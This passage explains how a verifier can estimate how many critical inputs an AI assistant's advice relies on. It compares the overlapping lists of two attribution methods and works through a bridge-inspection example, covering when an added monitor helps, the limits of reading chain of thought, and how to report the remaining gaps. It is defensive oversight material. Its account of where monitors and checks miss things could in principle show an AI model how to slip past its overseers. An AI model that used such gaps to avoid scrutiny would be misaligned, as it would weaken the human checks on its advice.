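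This can happen even if neither method is certain to miss any input, because their lists will overlap heavily if both mostly find the easy ones. Suppose there are 80 critical inputs, half conspicuous and half subtle, and each method independently finds 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each list has 40 inputs, and about 33 are on both. The estimated total is then about 49, which implies that the two methods together missed about 2 inputs, when they actually missed about 33.

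The estimate can also be too high, which is the safer mistake. This happens if the methods specialise in different kinds of input, because their lists then overlap less. It also happens if the lists include false alarms. If the six inputs found only by the second method are not critical, the corrected lists have 40 and 24 inputs with 24 in common, and the estimate falls to 40, which implies that none were missed. The verifier should therefore confirm each listed input by experiment before doing the calculation. If changing an input alone has no effect, the verifier should change it together with others.

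Mahran's theory suggests how to choose the methods. Under the theory, an extra monitor improves a group only if it can distinguish two situations that none of the others can. Removing one record at a time can't distinguish an irrelevant record from a backup, so a third method based on single removals would add nothing, however accurate. Removing records in pairs would distinguish them, and reading the chain of thought might, if the assistant mentions the backup. None of these methods would reliably find a fact that the model remembers but doesn't write down, so the estimate covers only the file.

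### Acting on the estimate

Whether four missed inputs are too many depends on how often records are wrong. If each missed input has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

With 24 missed inputs, the figure is about 71%. These figures are upper limits on the risk from missed records, because a false input may change the advice only in combination with another. But for a bridge, even a risk well below 19% could be unacceptable.

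The verifier can reduce the risk from an incomplete list by running the assistant on the 46 listed inputs alone. If the advice changes, something important is missing from the list, and restoring the other records in groups will help find it. If the advice stays the same and all 46 inputs are true, the advice no longer needs the missed inputs as support. This is the same as the restricted file, except that the verifier uses the methods' lists to choose what goes into it. Someone still has to read the excluded documents for signs of damage.

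Removing groups of the 46 records is also worthwhile, because a record loses its safety margin if its backup is false. The first groups to try are records that share a source, such as one gauge.

Restricting the data a model uses isn't always possible. An agent may have to read new pages as it works, and a model can't set aside what it learned in training. In those cases, a high miss rate is a reason to ask for an output that people can check, or to leave the decision to someone who doesn't depend on the assistant.

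The verifier's report should state the remaining gaps as specifically as the findings. For the bridge, it might record that the assistant gives the same advice when it has only 46 verified inputs, that two engineers read the other documents and found no sign of damage, and that a technician has recalibrated the shared gauge. It might also say that the file now includes a checked fatigue rate, but that nobody knows which other remembered facts the advice depends on. An engineer could then judge whether to order a new inspection before traffic returns.
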